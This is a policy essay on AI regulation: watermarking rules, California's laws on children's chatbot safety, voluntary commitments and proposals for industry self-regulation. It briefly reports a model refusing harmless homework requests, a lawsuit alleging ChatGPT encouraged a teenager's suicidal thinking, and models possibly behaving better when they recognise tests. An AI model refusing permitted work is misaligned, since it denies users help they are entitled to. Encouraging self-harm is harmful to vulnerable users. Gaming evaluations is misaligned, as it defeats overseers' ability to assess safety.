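China's government moved early, first requiring labels on AI-made audio and video in rules that took effect in January 2020. It issued broader rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, treats the 2022 rules as a warning against regulating too soon, because ChatGPT made them look dated and China issued new ones within a year. The vocabulary of the rules dated fastest, but the duty to label survived and became more detailed.

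In Europe and the United States, companies acted on marking images before governments did. Adobe began its project in 2019, long before any Western government required hidden marks. Later adopters may have been responding to governments. By the time OpenAI joined in 2024, leading developers had promised the White House that they would develop watermarks, and the EU had agreed on most of the AI Act.

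The best evidence that the AI Act caused companies to mark text is that OpenAI is marking ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can switch the feature on. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but says this is because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. Both companies give the Act as their reason for marking text.

Methods for marking AI-generated text existed before the law required marking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed one in 2022, and Google DeepMind tested its own on some of Gemini's users. But companies had a commercial reason not to mark text. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed by OpenAI said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival did not. A legal duty reduces the risk of losing users because it covers rivals too, as the federal rule on three-point seat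 belts did.

The marking code also had a more independent origin than Anthropic's draft bill. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six outside experts led the work, with more than 187 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. OpenAI was among the contributors. Companies still influenced the details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting, said the experts discussed the 200-token threshold with the major providers. She said watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts.

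### Is the law ahead of the technology?

IPTC says that no existing technique meets all four of the EU's criteria. An AI developer can still comply with an imperfect mark, because the act requires only what is technically feasible. By contrast, carmakers objected to the American braking rule because it required them to avoid all contact.

Requiring companies to mark AI-generated images is reasonable, since leading companies have shown that they can do it at scale. The bigger problem is that the public may not be told about the mark, and California's platform rules address this more directly than the EU's duties on developers.

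For text, the law is further ahead of the technology. The code requires a watermark on passages just over 200 tokens long. At about that length, OpenAI's detector misses one in five watermarked passages, even before anyone edits them. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". Because of the risk of errors, OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector. Anthropic restricts its own to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, plus some businesses. These restrictions are sensible while a school or an employer might treat a detection as proof of cheating, but they mean that most readers cannot check the text they read.

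The marks are also least useful against people who set out to deceive. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can skip the step that adds the watermark, and then benefits if the public comes to assume that unmarked content is genuine. Marks are better at catching careless or routine use, such as someone reposting an AI-generated picture without saying where it came from.

The code's most demanding requirement is that detectors work together. Fact-checkers now have to try each company's tool in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must provide an alternative, such as a shared detector or a public signal in the content that points to the right tool. This requirement is a little like a technology-forcing rule. The EU plans to review the code at least every two years, and can revise it without amending the act if the deadline or the 200-token threshold proves unrealistic.

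## Protections for children who use chatbots

California passed laws in 2025 and 2026 to protect children who use chatbots. The second law followed company practice in that it requires several protections OpenAI and Meta already offered. But the companies added most of those protections after families had sued over children's deaths, and California's first bill was already before the legislature when OpenAI announced its parental controls.

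Both laws cover "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. These can include general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as services such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Roughly half of teenagers have used a companion chatbot and 11% use one daily, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became the second law.

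### Deaths, lawsuits and new features

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, sues Character.AI |
| January 2025 | California senators introduce SB 243 |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, dies by suicide |
| August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI. Journalists report on internal Meta documents about "romantic" chats with children |
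| September 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls. The Federal Trade Commission asks seven companies how they protect children |
| October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes a stricter bill, AB 1064. Meta announces parental controls, and Character.AI says it will bar under-18s from its chatbots |
| December 2025 | Attorneys general from 42 states write to 13 AI companies demanding safeguards |
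| January 2026 | OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, propose a ballot measure |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, and California's legislature passes SB 1119 |
| September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 1119, known as Adam's Law |

The Raines allege in their lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. OpenAI announced its parental controls about a week after they sued. Character.AI had also added safeguards after lawsuits. Google, Snap and xAI introduced their own protections for younger users.

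The lawsuits became a greater threat to chatbot companies in May 2025, when a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The ruling let the Setzer case proceed as a product-defect claim. The case later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot was to blame. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides or psychiatric hospital stays, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026).

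### Finding out who is a child

ChatGPT switches a user to its teen version if the user gives an age from 13 to 17, or if software estimates that the user is under 18. The software estimates age from clues such as how and when somebody uses the service. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to children, and the software recognises 90% of the children but mistakes 10% of the adults for children. It will restrict 90 children and 90 adults, and leave 10 children with the adult version. A stricter setting would identify more children but also restrict more adults.

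Adults can then prove their age with an identity document or a face scan, but they give up some privacy to do so. These checks can also fail. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites an article on how people could use a video game in place of an identity card under Britain's Online Safety Act.

Knowing a user's age helps only if the chatbot then behaves differently. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots, some users described sexualised conversations that continued after they had given their age. Others objected to age limits because they used the chatbots for comfort or creative work, and a sudden ban removed a way of coping.

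### Parental controls

Many parental controls do little more than allow or block access. Google lets parents turn its Gemini chatbot on or off, while Apple and Microsoft let them block AI features. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) suggests that controls may work better if they apply to individual conversations, because what parents want to allow can depend on the details. OpenAI's controls work only if parents link their account to a teenager's. Parents can then switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier chats and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

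*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested these alerts. The researchers used an AI model to write questions a child might ask in seven risky areas, then reworded each one until ChatGPT gave an unsuitable answer or 15 attempts had failed. Testers entered selected questions through a child's account while the researchers watched the linked parent's email.

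No alerts arrived for fraud, hate speech, malware or privacy violations, and alerts about physical harm, pornography and health arrived only some of the time. ChatGPT rarely gave unsuitable answers, though it gave some on health and sex. It also refused harmless requests, including help with anatomy homework and advice on how to avoid being hacked.

OpenAI had promised alerts only for acute distress, so the lack of alerts about malware or fraud is not necessarily a malfunction. The patchy alerts about physical harm are more worrying. But the researchers wrote their questions with AI and did not check them against real children's conversations, and some emails may not have arrived. They also ran the test before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens.

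### Crisis referral, breaks and romance

A chatbot with crisis referral looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and directs the user to a helpline. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind a distressed teenager may be most likely to have. Limits on conversation length therefore have a safety purpose beyond reducing screen time.

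Break reminders are a weaker way to shorten conversations. SB 243 requires one at least every three hours, so a child who chats for two and a half hours may never see one, and any child who does see one can ignore it.

Developers can limit romantic behaviour by training the model or by giving it instructions. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of 18 chatbots in simulated conversations about mental health, used an instruction that gave the user's age as 13 to 17. The instruction also told the chatbot to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, to encourage the teenager to seek support from trusted people, and to direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help. A model may not follow such an instruction every time, and developers can apply it only to users they have identified as children.

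### The first California law

SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows a user is a child, it must also tell the child that the chatbot is AI, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for the child or urging the child to have sex. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

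Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) calls California's law the first state or federal law on companion chatbots, although New York had enacted a shorter one that May. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier draft describes two stronger provisions, which would have required independent audits and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use. Legislators removed the audit requirement after companies objected.

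AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a ban on chatbots for children, since no company can guarantee what a chatbot will write. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, which Common Sense had co-sponsored.

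### OpenAI's ballot measure

After the veto, Common Sense and OpenAI each planned to put a proposal to California's voters. OpenAI's mostly repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026), while Common Sense wanted to ban children from using some AI systems. The Common Sense proposal also included penalties of $25,000 per violation and let families sue for harm, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

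The two organisations merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. The official text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), says the law should require "readily available tools" such as age estimation and content filters. Its parental controls closely resembled OpenAI's and would have let parents switch off memory and receive an alert if their child was in danger. It went further than OpenAI's existing product by requiring yearly independent audits.

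Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), writing for a group of child-safety and technology campaigners, made several objections:

- The measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury, leaving out psychological harm.
- Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, with fines of $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct.
- Families could not bring class actions.
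- Audit reports would stay confidential.
- A company could decide not to alert parents if it thought an alert was against the child's interests.
- Changing the law would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, and only changes that furthered its purpose would be valid.

The first objection is partly overstated, because separate clauses covered eating disorders and chatbots that isolate children from their families. But the risk assessments and the alerts to parents depended on the narrow definition. The campaigners also suggested that an exemption for commercial use might cover ChatGPT. That is unlikely, because the exemption applied only to systems used exclusively by businesses. Their objection to the two-thirds rule is the strongest, because nobody yet knew how well the protections worked and the rule would have made mistakes hard to correct.

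OpenAI soon backed down and decided not to go ahead with the measure. The campaign groups Encode and Fairplay (2026) welcomed the decision on 12 February, but in March a wider coalition was still asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. Legislators then used the measure's framework as a starting point for their own bills.

### Adam's Law

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final law. The table compares it with the ballot measure and with what companies were already doing.

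| | Earlier company practice | Ballot measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | OpenAI predicts it, and Character.AI introduced checks | Company estimates it | Company uses an age signal from the user's device, or treats every user as a child |
| Risk of self-harm | OpenAI alerts linked parents | Company alerts linked parents, with an exception for the child's interests | Company alerts a linked parent or connects the child to a helpline |
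| Time limits | Meta lets parents set them | Parents can set them | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Memory | OpenAI lets parents switch it off | Parents can switch it off | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16 |
| Romance | OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid it | Limits on role-play that is sexual or harms real relationships | Company must take reasonable steps to prevent any simulated romantic interest |
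| Audits | No equivalent among these features | Every year | First by 2029, then every two years |
| Enforcement | None | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and families whose child suffers actual harm |

Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027. The fines can be much larger than under the ballot measure because they apply per child. The maximum is $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million.

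The device signal comes from another California law, which from 2027 lets parents enter a child's age when they set up a phone or computer. Apps then receive an age range without the child's name. This means each chatbot company doesn't have to collect identity documents, but the signal fails if a parent skips the step or the child borrows an adult's device.

When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets the company connect the child to a helpline instead of alerting a parent, although news reports had said an alert would be mandatory. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The July draft had required an alert within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm and allowed families to seek punitive damages. But the final version added the ban on simulated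 romance, which some campaigners had wanted.

Three days before the bill passed, legislators narrowed families' right to sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor that week, but that it was unclear whether he had any role in the changes. On the day of the amendment, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter supporting the bill (OpenAI, 2026).

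TechNet, an industry group, objected to applying the same time limits to companion services and general assistants. A 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT for schoolwork could run out of time, and if no parent has linked an account, nobody can change the limit. The limits also apply to each company separately, so a child can spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then move to another's.

Companies that bar children avoid most of the duties, which could encourage others to follow Character.AI. Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in protection, because it deletes SB 243's special duties toward children, apparently from 1 January 2027, before most of their replacements take effect.

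Other legislatures have done less or taken different approaches. By July 2026 New York had passed another chatbot bill, which built on the language of California's vetoed AB 1064. Congress had not passed a comparable law by 31 August, when O'Leary (2026) referred to "the absence of federal action" in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*.

### Did a better product lead the law?

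Injuries and lawsuits best explain both the new features and the laws. Legislators introduced SB 243 eight months before OpenAI announced its parental controls, so those controls cannot have inspired it. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that the bill drew more attention after Adam Raine's death and the revelations about Meta. The second law is named after him, and the legislators who wrote it say his death was much of the reason for it.

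Lawsuits were probably the immediate cause of OpenAI's controls, because SB 243 had been pending for months before OpenAI introduced them. In Character.AI's case, the influence of lawsuits is harder to separate from that of legislation. The company announced its ban on under-18s after several lawsuits, but also 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243 and promised to work on another bill. ChatGPT for Teens is even weaker evidence of what a company would do unprompted, since OpenAI launched it only 13 days before the legislature passed Adam's Law.

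Existing products influenced what the second law required. OpenAI's controls resembled those in the ballot measure, and legislators built on the measure's framework. The controls also made it easier to write a law that let children keep using chatbots, as Newsom had said he wanted when he vetoed AB 1064. But companies had no common standard, and the law's default time limits, audits and right to sue went beyond the features they had introduced.

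Adam's Law leaves existing legal claims in place, so a company that follows it can still be sued for negligence. Such lawsuits may reveal failures that the audits miss, especially before the first audits are due in 2029.

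## What makes AI products easier or harder to regulate this way

Turning a company's safety practice into law works best when companies keep their voluntary promises, somebody can measure safety, customers will pay for it, and the law can keep up with changes in the product. AI products meet these conditions unevenly. For example, a parent can check whether a chatbot has a time limit, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can check how well the company protects its models from theft.

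### Do voluntary promises hold?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and mark AI-generated images. They said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid outsiders for finding flaws. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

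The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The average for marking images and audio was 92%, but companies that made no such products could get full marks. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

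These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67% on security, so the others could probably have disclosed something. The scores also don't show which practices the companies would have adopted without the promises.

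The chemical industry has tested voluntary promises for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to join. It contained more than 100 management practices but, like the AI safety frameworks, let each company set its own targets. Members also assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

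King and Lenox used federal records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996 to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. The results are therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

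*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, or 69%, though a second method put that number at only 0.66. Perhaps members tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys the company's own property, while pollution mostly harms other people. By that reasoning, AI companies should protect their model weights well, because a theft would hurt them too, so their low scores on security may be due more to secrecy than to neglect.

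The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that this had no discernible effect on emissions on average, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. These results are a reason to doubt that outside audits will make AI companies safer, especially if the auditors only check that a company follows its own procedures. The nuclear industry's institute had a stronger threat, which was to give its own assessment of a member to the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that it did this twice, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case.

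### Can anyone measure safety?

A crash test puts every car through the same impact and measures the forces on a dummy. Regulators can repeat the test and compare its results with real crashes. The test still took years to get right, as the history of air bags shows, but everyone knew what it was supposed to measure.

AI evaluations are less straightforward. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) points out that people can use a language model in far more ways than its developer could anticipate or test. The results can also be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge.

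A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as some cars have. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had noticed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, which suggests that AI evaluators should also study models in real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

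Another difficulty is that scores on safety tests often rise with a model's general ability, according to studies that Arbel cites. A model that knows more facts, for example, may make fewer false statements. If a law required a score of 80 on such a test, a developer whose model scored 70 could comply by training a more powerful model, which might also be better at helping somebody build a weapon.

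Hadfield and Clark want governments to regulate by results, and for driverless cars they suggest limits on accident rates. For biological weapons, they would start with the general principle that a regulator's tests should give "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists. A group of experts would decide what that means. This is a sensible start, but it relies on judgement more than a crash test does, since a crash test produces a number.

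Some AI protections are much easier to test than others. A researcher can count how often a detector finds a watermark after editing, or pose as a distressed child and see whether a parent receives an alert. Governments could write performance standards for these features now. Protections against rare catastrophes, the main subject of the safety frameworks, are the hardest to test.

### Does safety sell?

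About 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if this slows progress, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). But they may choose differently as customers, as OpenAI found when it asked ChatGPT users about marking ChatGPT's text.

Businesses have more reason to pay for safety, because a chatbot that leaks data or gives bad advice can cost them money. CIO Dive reports that many already have outside firms audit their AI systems. But a bank gains little from a developer's precautions against biological weapons, since an attack would mostly harm others.

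A government could insist on such precautions when it buys AI. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. But a government could also use its purchasing power to ask for fewer restrictions.

Insurers are unlikely to make up for weak demand. Thomas notes that cyber insurers have recently persuaded customers to take basic precautions, such as installing software updates promptly, but only after decades of failure. Private cover for catastrophes is small. The pool of American nuclear insurers offers policies of $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. An AI developer also has little reason to insure against the full damage of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway.

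If customers do not pay for safety, competitors can gain by cutting it. Bores gives the example of a company that tests a model for six months, loses customers to one that tests for three, and then cuts its own testing to three months for the next model. Thomas says OpenAI has already shortened its safety testing under competitive pressure.

### Open-weight and foreign rivals

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that users can then remove its safeguards, often cheaply, and that the developer usually cannot monitor what they do. Open-weight developers would therefore find it almost impossible to follow a law that required every developer to screen users' requests, as Anthropic does for help with biological weapons. Exempting them would leave a large gap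 in the law, while banning their models would give companies such as Anthropic a big advantage. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open-weight models probably outweighed the extra risk, but that this could change.

Foreign developers are another source of competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that, as of early 2025, the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months. It argues that abandoning safety rules to stay ahead makes little sense if the lead disappears within months. But a small gap makes it easier for customers to switch to a developer that skips an expensive precaution. A government can impose its rules on foreign companies that sell in its market, as the United States did with Peugeot's seat belts, but it has much less control over a model that people have already downloaded.

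### Can the law keep pace?

AI laws have followed company practice much faster than most of the earlier rules did.

| Practice | Early adopter | Rule in force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belts in front seats | Volvo, 1959 | New US cars, 1973 | 14 years |
| Stability control | Mercedes-Benz and BMW, 1997 in the US | All new US cars, 2011 | 14 years |
| Food hazard plans | Pillsbury, which presented its method in 1971 | All US meat plants, 2000 | 29 years |
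| AI safety frameworks | Anthropic, 2023 | California, 2026 | Just over 2 years |
| Parental controls on chatbots | OpenAI, 2025 | California, 2027 | Under 2 years |

AI products also change much faster than cars. The promises to the White House in July 2023 listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the most powerful models. By the time California's law on safety frameworks took effect two and a half years later, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4. Ball says developers also adjust their existing models almost every week.

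Ball warned in 2025 that laws based on the size of a model would soon be out of date. Thresholds designed before "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from training after the main stage, would have missed some of the most advanced ones. He also estimated that training methods were becoming around 400% more efficient each year. Even if the computing power needed for a given ability fell only to a quarter each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ two years later, far below the American threshold. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fall below 10²⁶ suggests that Ball's concern was justified.

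Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, which would avoid some of the problem because the rules would cover everything the company builds, including models it uses only internally. Banking regulators wrote a particular method, value at risk, into law. Requiring a company to follow its own safety framework avoids this, but if the company can easily update the framework, it can also easily weaken it.

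### Rewards for safety

To address weak demand, Arbel proposes "catalytic regulation", which rewards companies for safety instead of punishing them for neglecting it. Developers would get tax credits for safety research, and customers would get credits for using certified models. Companies with good safety records would have priority for federal contracts, and perhaps three organisations a year would win a presidential medal. Arbel also suggests compulsory licences for patented safety methods at modest royalties, which might have solved the problem with table saws.

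He models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases and led to hundreds of new drugs. He argues that even rich AI companies need a similar incentive, because OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and gave the team only 1% to 2%.

The main objection to the tax credit is that safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. Arbel acknowledges this and proposes audits, and he doubts that companies would design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a company could just relabel work it already does. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety research and $200 million on teaching its model to follow instructions better. If the credit is 20%, describing all of this as safety research raises the payment from $20 million to $60 million without funding any new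 work.

Priority for contracts and credits for customers both require certifying which models are safe, and Arbel admits that nobody yet has a full set of criteria. Prizes cost little, but companies that don't care about them can ignore them. Arbel cites an estimate that the benefits of an American award for quality management were about 820 times its costs, but the agency that runs the award commissioned the estimate, so it may be biased.

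### An industry body that can punish its members

Thomas proposes giving legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. He bases the proposal on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms. The firms must belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. A federal agency supervises FINRA. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect when FINRA publishes them, though the agency has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes often take a few months.

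Under Thomas's plan, Congress would require every frontier developer to join and fund the Forum. If a model scored above a certain level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run more tests before releasing it. The Forum could suspend the model if the developer refused. Members could also agree on safety standards without breaking competition law.

This would provide the penalties that Responsible Care lacked. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores on the White House promises, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. But all six were among the first to make the promises, and some are among the richest companies in the industry, so the Forum may have contributed little to their scores.

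The strongest reason to doubt this approach is the risk of regulatory capture. Thomas expects the Forum to have perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on its board. To limit that risk, he would add independent directors, protect whistleblowers and let a new federal agency overrule the Forum. He also argues that compliance costs would not keep out newcomers, who already need billions of dollars to build a frontier model. Much would depend on the agency, and a government that could create a strong one could also use it to regulate developers directly. The Forum's advantages would be speed and technical knowledge, since it could pay market salaries and borrow staff from its members.

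### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark propose that governments license several private regulators. The government would set the required results, and the regulators would work out how to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete on price and convenience, while the government checked that none won business by being lenient.

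The risk is that they would do so anyway. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak federal oversight of Boeing before two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. They also admit that an industry of only two or three companies could not support several competing regulators. The idea may therefore suit AI in banking or hiring better than developing frontier models.

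Ball's version is voluntary. Developers that earned a private regulator's certificate would be protected from most lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. If the government revoked a negligent regulator's licence, all its clients would lose this protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid the most lenient regulators. But the government might hesitate to punish a regulator with many important clients. The protection would also give developers less reason to prevent misuse. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which are not liable when a fraudster makes a call. The comparison is weak because an AI model, unlike a telephone line, can refuse a suspicious request.

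California considered a similar bargain. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would have given civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI models. The law Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 contains no such immunity. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the state must set criteria by 2028 for approving private verifiers, but that no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that met the state's standards would be relevant but not conclusive. Learned Hand treated common practice among tug owners in much the same way. Because developers can choose not to hire a verifier, Thomas's complaint that a voluntary scheme could not stop competition from eroding safety still applies.

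### Should minimum rules come first?

Bores thinks governments should set minimum rules first, so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. He cites cybersecurity as a precedent. New York imposed security requirements on financial companies in 2017, and in 2019 on any business that handled New Yorkers' data. The state enforced the rules, and Wall Street did not move away. This is a good reply to the claim that minimum rules drive out business, though it does not show how much safer the data became.

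Arbel would start with rewards, partly because he thinks nobody knows enough about AI safety to write good requirements. He writes that AI does not yet have its three-point seat belt. This is a strong argument against a fixed legal test for when a model is too dangerous to release, because the available tests are still poor. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to protect model weights from theft, because security experts already know many of the necessary precautions and can test them by trying to break in. The EU already has such a requirement for the most powerful models, and other governments could adopt one without waiting for better AI evaluations.
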